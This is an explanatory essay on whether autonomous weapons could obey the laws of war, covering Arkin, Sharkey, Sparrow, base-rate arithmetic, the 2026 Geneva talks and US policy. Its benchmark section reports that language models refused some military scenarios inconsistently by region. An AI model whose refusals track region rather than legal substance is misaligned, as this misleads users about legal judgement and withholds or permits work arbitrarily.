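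Published figures from the survey also differ. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report that 44% of the soldiers said they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. The other 56% did not agree, compared with 45% in Arkin's account. They also report that 6% had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant and 13% had needlessly damaged property.

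A bigger problem for Arkin's argument is that the survey mostly covers abuse. It defined mistreatment as stealing from noncombatants, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking people. The answers don't show how often soldiers shot civilians they mistook for fighters. The fact that a drone won't steal from civilians is not evidence that it can tell them from fighters.

Soldiers can also improve. Warner and colleagues describe a training session of 60 to 90 minutes in which leaders discussed clips from films such as *Platoon* with their soldiers. In one brigade, the share reporting needless damage to property was 13.6% among 397 soldiers surveyed before the training and 5.0% among 421 surveyed afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The training may not explain the whole change, because there was no untrained brigade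 for comparison and by the second survey the soldiers knew which answers their leaders wanted. But the training was cheap, and an army could use it immediately.

### Sharkey's reply

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that misconduct by soldiers doesn't show that robots would do better. He would rather spend the money on training and supervising soldiers than on what he calls "hopeware". In his view, robots lack adequate senses, a usable definition of a civilian, and the common sense to understand what is happening around them.

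Sharkey's example of poor sensing is the Israeli Harpy, a flying weapon that searches for radar signals and dives at any radar that its database does not list as friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. Cameras and heat sensors may detect that something is human, but Sharkey thought they could reveal little more. He noted that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

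A programmer could easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer would then need a definition of "civilian" that it could apply. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which lawyers can use but which doesn't give a programmer anything to measure.

Sharkey thought machines might manage some visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but he suspected that matching human judgement on a battlefield might never be computationally feasible. Part of this forecast is out of date. Models can now describe a photograph in detail, and a program that learns from labelled examples doesn't need a written definition of a civilian. But someone still has to supply the labels. A man photographed with a rifle could be a fighter or a farmer, and a better camera will not show his legal status.

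Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. He borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for names that describe what programmers hope a program does. Sharkey compares the "guilt" total in Arkin's design to a thermostat. He quotes a 2012 report by a Pentagon advisory board, which warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners distracts people from "ensuring operational morality". The criticism is fair, but Arkin can restate his main claim without this vocabulary by predicting that armies using these weapons would wrongly kill fewer civilians. Testing that prediction requires error rates, whether or not a robot can be humane.

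### Reading intentions

Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argue that telling fighters from civilians often requires working out what people intend. They think people do this partly through emotion, since a system without emotions cannot use its own to predict how others feel or act. In Human Rights Watch's example, a frightened mother runs towards her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear, but a robot might detect only someone running towards it and two armed people.

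Robots lack the way of understanding people that Guarini and Bello identify, but it isn't the only one. A model could learn from thousands of recordings how frightened parents run and shout. Its accuracy would still be in question, especially for people who behave differently from those in the recordings.

Four cases show where patience and better sensors would help.

| Person | What a robot might detect | What it would have to establish |
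|---|---|---|
| Child with a toy gun | A small figure aiming something gun-shaped | Whether the gun is real and the child means to fire it |
| Fighter lying on the ground | A body that hardly moves | Whether he is too badly hurt to fight |
| Man waving a cloth | A raised arm and perhaps a dropped weapon | Whether he is surrendering |
| Farmer with a rifle | A rifle and a man walking | Whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting |

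The example of the child with the gun supports Arkin's argument best, because a robot can wait to find out whether the gun fires, as long as nobody else is in the line of fire.

Waiting can also help a robot avoid attacking a wounded fighter. Human Rights Watch imagines a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once and might shoot him again unnecessarily because it cannot tell whether he is badly wounded, slightly hurt, faking, or just knocked over by the blast. A cautious robot could instead keep watching him and call for soldiers to take him prisoner, if any are nearby. A drone hundreds of miles from friendly forces would have to either let him go or attack a man who may be unable to fight.

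Recognising a white flag is easy compared with judging whether the surrender is genuine. If enemy fighters learn that a robot always holds its fire when it detects a white flag, some of them will carry one into an attack. They can try the same trick on soldiers, but if it works on one robot, it will work on every robot with the same software. If programmers respond by making the robots require more proof of surrender, the robots will kill some people who are really giving up.

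Watching for longer helps least with the farmer, because after an hour he may just still be carrying a rifle, which he may need against thieves or wild animals. A drone could follow him for days and record him meeting armed men without showing whether he had joined them or was selling them food. Sharkey mentions children whom fighters force to carry empty rifles. A robot could identify the child and the rifle correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

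### When 95% accuracy is not enough

A robot's accuracy can be misleading if civilians greatly outnumber combatants. Suppose a village contains 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about each group. It will correctly flag 19 of the combatants. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. The share of civilians among those it flags is

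49 / (49 + 19) ≈ 72%.

The result depends on both the classifier and the place:

| Combatants per 1,000 people | Accuracy on combatants | Accuracy on civilians | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 20 | 95% | 99% | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 95% | 99.9% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 500 | 95% | 95% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
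| 900 | 95% | 95% | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

This matters for the certainty threshold in Arkin's governor. If engineers tested the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, 95% of the people it flagged would be combatants, and they might conclude that anyone it flags is 95% likely to be one. In the village, the probability is only 28%. A governor with a 90% threshold would allow the attack if it used the test figure. The threshold has to apply to the probability in the place of the attack, so somebody must first estimate how many combatants are there, and intelligence about that is often poor.

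Making the classifier stricter would protect civilians, but it would also miss more combatants, some of whom may go on to kill people. If everyone were instead checked twice, and the second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only about 12% of the people flagged twice would be civilians. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistake, because a farmer carrying a rifle can look like a combatant both times.

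The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, so a soldier who judged people by their appearance and was right 95% of the time would be just as dangerous in this village. An army can reduce the danger by requiring further evidence, such as a hostile act, before anyone fires. Robots could follow that rule too, if they could recognise a hostile act.

The example also supports the limit Arkin sets in his notes for the radio programme The World, where he excludes such robots from places with high concentrations of civilians. Where 900 of every 1,000 people are combatants, fewer than 1% of those flagged would be civilians. But each of the 100 civilians there would face the same 5% risk as the villagers, so the limit reduces the number of mistakes without making any individual civilian safer.

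### Weighing lives against military advantage

Even if a machine could identify civilians perfectly, someone would still have to judge how much civilian harm is acceptable in an attack. Sharkey divides this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce the harm. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, such software might reduce the deaths at a school of 200 children to fifty. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, and he thinks only an accountable commander should make that decision.

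Human Rights Watch takes a similar view and quotes the US Air Force, which calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination". The group imagines an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may drive into the area. The leader's importance may also depend on the stage of the war.

Proportionality judgments can still be expressed in numbers. Suppose a commander approves an attack that he expects to kill two civilians, but would refuse it if he expected ten deaths. He has set a limit somewhere between the two, whether or not he thinks of it as a number. Health services also compare unlike things when they decide how much to pay for a drug that prolongs life. But, as with Arkin's table, the limit would need revising whenever the leader moved, lost his troops or started peace talks. Sharkey adds that a strike may turn the local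 population against the attacker, which could cancel the advantage.

It is also unclear whether human commanders judge proportionality well. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The Red Cross's commentary on the law allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". People can use these standards to identify an outrageous decision, but not to show that ordinary ones are accurate. If ten commanders set limits ranging from two to twenty civilian deaths for the same attack, a machine that chose eight would look reasonable, but nobody could prove it right or wrong. A commander can at least explain what he expects the attack to achieve, and other people can question him before it happens.

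### Tests and battlefield reports

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models' compliance with the laws of war in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 92.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5%. The large open model Qwen3.5 scored 79.0%, and the small Llama-3.2-3B scored 31.0%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the top scores are probably out of date. The small model's low score may matter more for weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link has to rely on whatever software it can carry.

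Disproportionate force was the most common violation (38%), followed by attacks on protected sites (27%) and indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19%). The best models usually avoided flagrant violations but sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing aims. This fits Sharkey's view that proportionality is the harder part, though it is evidence against any claim that machines cannot handle such questions at all.

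A model's refusals could also depend on where a scenario was set. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, but no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was just as severe. The law does not vary by region in this way, so the refusals are poor evidence of legal judgement.

Proportionality is harder to score than distinction. In simulations of military planning, Drinkall counts any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of the law, and separately counts strikes on "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. A high count of dual-use strikes is not evidence of illegality. Attacking a power station, for example, may be lawful or unlawful depending on the civilian harm and the military advantage, so someone has to examine each case.

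These tests also give the model the facts in writing, so good results are weak evidence of how it would do in the village with 20 combatants.

There is much less evidence from the battlefield. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry describes a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Like the border gun, such a drone does not distinguish between people. Anews, a Turkish news site, notes that public information often doesn't reveal how involved people were in particular attacks. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which mistakes the machine made.

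The Red Cross warned in November 2026 that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. The UN human rights office questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires. A model that scored 100% on written scenarios would not resolve either concern.

### Omand's moral variables

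David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used to share these doubts. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded that nobody could program an autonomous weapon for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Recent AI changed his mind, as he explains in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026.

Omand says that before an attack, a person has to judge whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, how much the attack would achieve, how many civilians it might kill, whether there is a less harmful way, and whether there is time to wait. He thinks a trained system could make these trade-offs using weights set by a commander. The system would log its weights so that others could inspect and challenge them, which is rarely possible with a decision a soldier made in three seconds under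 fire. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, citing his interview with The Guardian, reports that an operator would assign priorities to six moral variables before a mission.

If the drone ranked its variables in a strict order, with civilian safety first, it could never accept even a tiny risk to a civilian to save a city. If it weighted them instead, someone would have to decide how many expected deaths a given advantage is worth, which is again the hard problem of judging proportionality. Omand's proposal leaves that decision to the commander and makes it visible. This is better than hiding the decision, though it could still be wrong.

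A log is less useful for mistakes of identity. It might show that the drone weighed civilian lives exactly as its commander wanted but classified a farmer as a soldier with 96% confidence. Omand expects machines to make fewer errors than people, but gives no test results to support this.

Omand's strongest example is a warship with only seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. People may well be too slow to respond, but the ship is shooting at machines and seldom has to identify civilians. He accepts that fighting in a crowded city requires far more ethical understanding than fighting at sea.

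According to RTVI, Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, told The Guardian that Omand's position was senseless and dangerous. Cole argues that AI only processes data and cannot make judgements, such as telling a combatant from a civilian or comparing deaths with military advantage. A system that only processes data might still make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, so his general point is not decisive. His more specific claim, that machines can't tell who is a combatant, is much stronger, and Omand's weights do not address it.

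Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told RTVI that he expected AI to follow the laws of war better than people do. He also said that people would certainly switch off a drone's moral code when they wanted to. If he is right about both, a drone's good record in tests would not protect civilians from an operator who decided to ignore the law.

### A fair comparison with soldiers

A fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with soldiers on the ground and also with a remote operator who has the same sensors. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the benefits of better sensors, or of keeping soldiers out of danger, for benefits of autonomy. The fighting would also have to be similar, because Warner and colleagues found that frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of unethical behaviour. Comparing robots on quiet patrols with soldiers in heavy fighting would bias the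 results in the robots' favour.

The test would need to measure the share of civilians encountered that each attacked, the number of combatants each spared, and the harm those combatants later did. A robot that never fired would attack no civilians, but it would be useless to an army.

To be 95% confident that a robot wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000 as a combatant, researchers would need to test it in about 3,000 varied encounters with civilians and see no mistakes. They could use actors and recorded scenes with no live weapon, but these trials might not show how the robot would handle a real enemy, who would look for ways to deceive it as soon as it appeared. To test proportionality judgments, researchers could give the same case files to machines and experienced commanders, then ask military lawyers to judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. They should also report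 how much the commanders disagreed with one another.

Some armies lack the data on their own soldiers that they would need to compare them with robots. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry could test its robots thoroughly and still be unable to show that they were safer than its soldiers.

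## Responsibility, dignity and the rules states are negotiating

Even if engineers solved these problems and built a robot that obeyed the laws of war perfectly, many people would still object to it. Such a robot would never shoot a farmer by mistake, fire on surrendering soldiers, or attack when the expected harm to civilians was excessive. In 2023 a speaker told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that an algorithm might determine what is legal but could never determine what is ethical, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The two main objections in the debate are that nobody would be responsible for the deaths such a robot caused and that no machine should decide to kill a person.

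### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, who also proposed the Turing triage test, set out the first objection in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons. The machine has not misidentified them. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this could stand trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the machine. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

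1. An army fights justly only if someone bears responsibility for each killing.
2. The programmer of an autonomous weapon is not fairly responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it out is not fairly responsible either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. So it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, since he thinks we treat people like vermin if we kill them and nobody has to answer for it. For the second, he points out that programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. A weapon that learns will also make choices its programmers did not foresee, and he compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He supports the third premise by arguing that an officer's orders determine less of what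 a weapon does as it becomes more autonomous. As for the machine, he thinks responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and he doubts that anyone could punish something that cannot suffer.

He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their officers cannot fully control them, but who are too young to bear full responsibility. His argument therefore covers machines that fall between fixed-rule weapons and full moral agents. The people who wrote the rules for a fixed-rule weapon and deployed it remain responsible for what it does, while a full moral agent could be responsible for its own actions. Arkin's governor is close to a fixed-rule weapon because it cannot learn.

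Sparrow's own example also doesn't apply to a robot that obeys the law perfectly, because that robot would never bomb the surrendering soldiers. It would still cause lawful deaths, such as those of the people in the taxi beside the convoy. Nobody deserves punishment for a lawful death, but the victims' families could reasonably ask for an explanation. The officer who chose the mission can usually give one, so the argument is much weaker against a perfect robot than against the flawed robots that armies might use.

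### Who could answer for the deaths

Most replies to Sparrow deny the third premise. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits robots awkwardly because it assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot probably cannot form criminal intent. It is simpler to treat the robot as a weapon and ask whether the officer used it recklessly.

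Suppose, for example, that tests show a robot wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilians it meets, and an officer sends it to a town where it will meet 500. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The officer cannot predict whom the robot will attack, but he can know that he is taking a 39% risk that it will attack someone. We blame a driver who speeds past a school even though he could not have known which child would run out. Sparrow's third premise therefore seems too broad. It is more convincing when the officer has good evidence that the risk is one in a million, because then he is not being reckless and someone may still die.

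In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high rank could cover such cases by agreeing in advance to take the blame for whatever the robot does. This also denies the third premise, since it lets a person take on responsibility voluntarily. But a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime. Advance agreement works better for the duties to explain a death, compensate the family or resign, duties that public officials often accept for mistakes they did not make.

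Arkin's responsibility adviser combines advance agreement with a record of who authorised the robot and which obligations that person accepted. The record provides evidence if an army denies that anyone gave an order. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft law that would require American autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. Such records support rejecting the third premise by showing what the officer knew, but evidence that an officer gave authorisation is not enough to show that he deserves prison for what followed.

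Product liability is a reply to the second premise. The law can make a company pay for a defective product even if no engineer was at fault, which gives companies a reason to build safer robots. Product liability would be harder to apply to weapons. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court largely protected military contractors from claims about design defects if they had followed precise specifications approved by the government and warned it of the dangers they knew about. Paying compensation is also different from answering for a killing, so someone who accepts Sparrow's first premise might say that compensation isn't enough.

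Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected Sparrow's first premise in 2016. They argued that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. On this view, robots that exposed civilians to less danger than soldiers do could be permissible even if some of the deaths were nobody's fault. Societies already accept medicines that will kill a few patients through no one's fault, but patients, unlike civilians in a war zone, usually agree to take the medicine and hope to benefit from it. Armies also already cause deaths that are nobody's fault, such as when an artillery shell falls short because of a defect that nobody could have found. If applied strictly, the premise would condemn much of ordinary war.

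### Killing without understanding

The second objection would remain even if an officer accepted responsibility for every death. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to give machines the authority to kill, because killing can be legitimate only if it involves human judgement. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council.

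They argue, roughly, that a killer should be able to understand what it means to end a person's life and consider whether there is good enough reason to do it. A machine cannot understand this, so it fails to respect the person's dignity even when the attack is legal. The Red Cross (ICRC) adds that delegating such decisions diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapon. One of its experts, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), said that autonomous weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations."

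A conscript asleep in his tent is a good test of the dignity argument. Either a robot or a soldier may lawfully kill him, but the soldier might recognise someone like himself and leave him alone. Heyns thought it mattered that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. But another soldier might hate the conscript and enjoy killing him, and it is hard to see how that respects his dignity more than being killed by a robot would.

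The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that it makes little difference to people under attack whether the weapon has a human operator. A bomb has no understanding, and a gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees the people he kills. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, ordinary warfare has been violating it for more than a century. Asaro and Heyns could answer that the gunner, rather than the shell, at least decided to attack that place at that time.

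Landmines are a harder case for both sides, because nobody decides to attack the person who steps on one. The ICRC (2026) notes in its position paper on autonomous weapons that states first restricted anti-personnel mines and then prohibited them entirely. States acted because mines harm soldiers and children alike, and a robot that obeyed the law perfectly would not have that fault. The precedent therefore supports a ban on weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians more strongly than a ban on weapons that can.

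A ban could also lead to more deaths among the people whose dignity it would protect. If robots wrongly killed five civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed ten, a ban would mean five more deaths. Someone who believes that dignity cannot be traded against lives may accept this, but would then have to explain why bombing is acceptable. The dignity argument is more persuasive when applied to the side using the weapon. A country whose citizens never have to face the decision to kill may find it easier to go on killing, whatever its victims experience.

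### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz (2026) objects in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that, despite a large literature on the "responsibility gap", attention has stayed on how to make military AI comply with the law. Engineers and officials discuss responsibility by design and technical requirements, and she thinks a flexible label such as "responsible AI" can remove ethical thought from the discussion.

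Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people. She traces the word to a Latin verb for pledging, and takes it to mean answering to the people our actions affect and treating them as human beings instead of data points. By contrast, an operator can accept the responsibility that Arkin's adviser records without thinking about any particular person. She wants people to ask whether their present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make instruments of violence comply with the law.

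Her question applies directly to the perfect robot. The laws of war regulate how armies fight, so a robot could comply with them in every engagement of a war that its government started only because no soldiers were at risk. The 2023 UN resolution expressed the same concern, that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, adds that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it.

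But the question is hard to answer, and the answer may vary by country. Armour and remotely controlled drones also protect soldiers, so they too might tempt governments into wars. A small country that used robots to stop an invasion might prevent more violence than it caused. Schwarz is right that a legal review of a weapon cannot settle the question, because the reviewers examine the weapon and not the policy of the government that buys it.

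### The Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged the convention's Seventh Review Conference to give the experts one year to negotiate a protocol.

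The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without doing so. It gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported.

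WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations. It adds that the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

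Diplomats accused Russia of obstructing the negotiations in bad faith but described the Americans as looking for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's reporting. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. In 2023 it opposed the UN resolution partly because, in its view, the text undermined the expert group that the convention had set up. At the 2026 conference, its objections over procedural rules forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International.

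Reports conflict on the European position. Antena 3 lists European and NATO members among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

In October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 resolution passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, so the number of supporters has barely changed. The request is stronger, though, because the earlier resolution mainly asked the secretary-general for a report. The Assembly can act by majority vote, so supporters could start treaty negotiations there without Russia's agreement. States also went outside the convention to ban cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty made this way would not bind countries that refused to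 join, probably including some of the main producers of autonomous weapons.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. One of its experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that two categories are unacceptable: weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and weapons that directly target people.

Its reasons for the second category are partly legal. A soldier can surrender or fall wounded seconds before a strike, which changes whether the law permits an attack. In a working paper for the expert group's August session, the ICRC (2026) warned that these weapons could violate the rule against denying quarter (refusing to spare people who surrender). It also expected them to spread to policing, where force has to be a last resort. A perfect robot would avoid the first problem and perhaps the second, but the argument from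 dignity would remain.

### American policy in 2026

American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. This judgement does not require manual control, so an officer who decides when, where and why to release a robot could satisfy the directive even if the robot then selected its own targets.

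The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon now has to notify Congress.

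These rules may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and public sources do not make clear whether the new version is finished. The memorandum requires AI systems to operate lawfully and makes commanders accountable for obligations concerning free speech, surveillance and the civil liberties of American citizens. That passage does little to settle who would be responsible if a robot killed a foreign civilian.

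Other changes suggest that the Pentagon expects to rely more on autonomy. In a targeting doctrine revised in April, it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. In September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to plan a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

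Hegseth had also instructed the Pentagon in January to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The dispute was partly about whether legality should be the only limit. The Senate committee's draft law would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, however well the AI performed. The House version is less specific, and neither had become law when Liang wrote in the summer.

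### Whether obeying the law would be enough

The disagreement in Geneva is only partly about what robots can do. Some participants assume that a robot could follow the law, or would at least allow one that did, while others would restrict even a robot that followed it perfectly.

| Position | What its supporters want | Would perfect compliance be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human judgement, testing and review, without a ban | Largely, if people still decide how to use the weapon |
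| Russia | No new binding rules | Yes |
| ICRC, on unpredictable weapons | A ban | Probably, if operators could also predict the effects |
| ICRC, on weapons that target people | A ban | No, because of human dignity |
| Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition | A ban on weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control | No |
| Sparrow | Someone responsible for each killing | Only if someone could fairly answer for lawful deaths |
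| Schwarz | Attention to whether new weapons make the future more violent | No |

Whether a requirement for "meaningful human control" would stop even a perfect robot from acting alone depends on what the phrase means. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025. A perfect robot could not act alone if a person must approve each attack, but it might easily qualify if a person must understand the weapon and limit where and for how long it operates. The experts will have to choose between these meanings or find wording that lets each government keep its own interpretation.

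The ICRC's line is clearer but has an odd result. It would allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, within limits, and forbid a border gun that fires at people, however accurate it became. A drone that attacks military lorries would probably be allowed because it targets vehicles. The drivers would still die because of a machine's choice, and it is not obvious why their dignity should depend on whether the drone was aiming at them or at the lorry.
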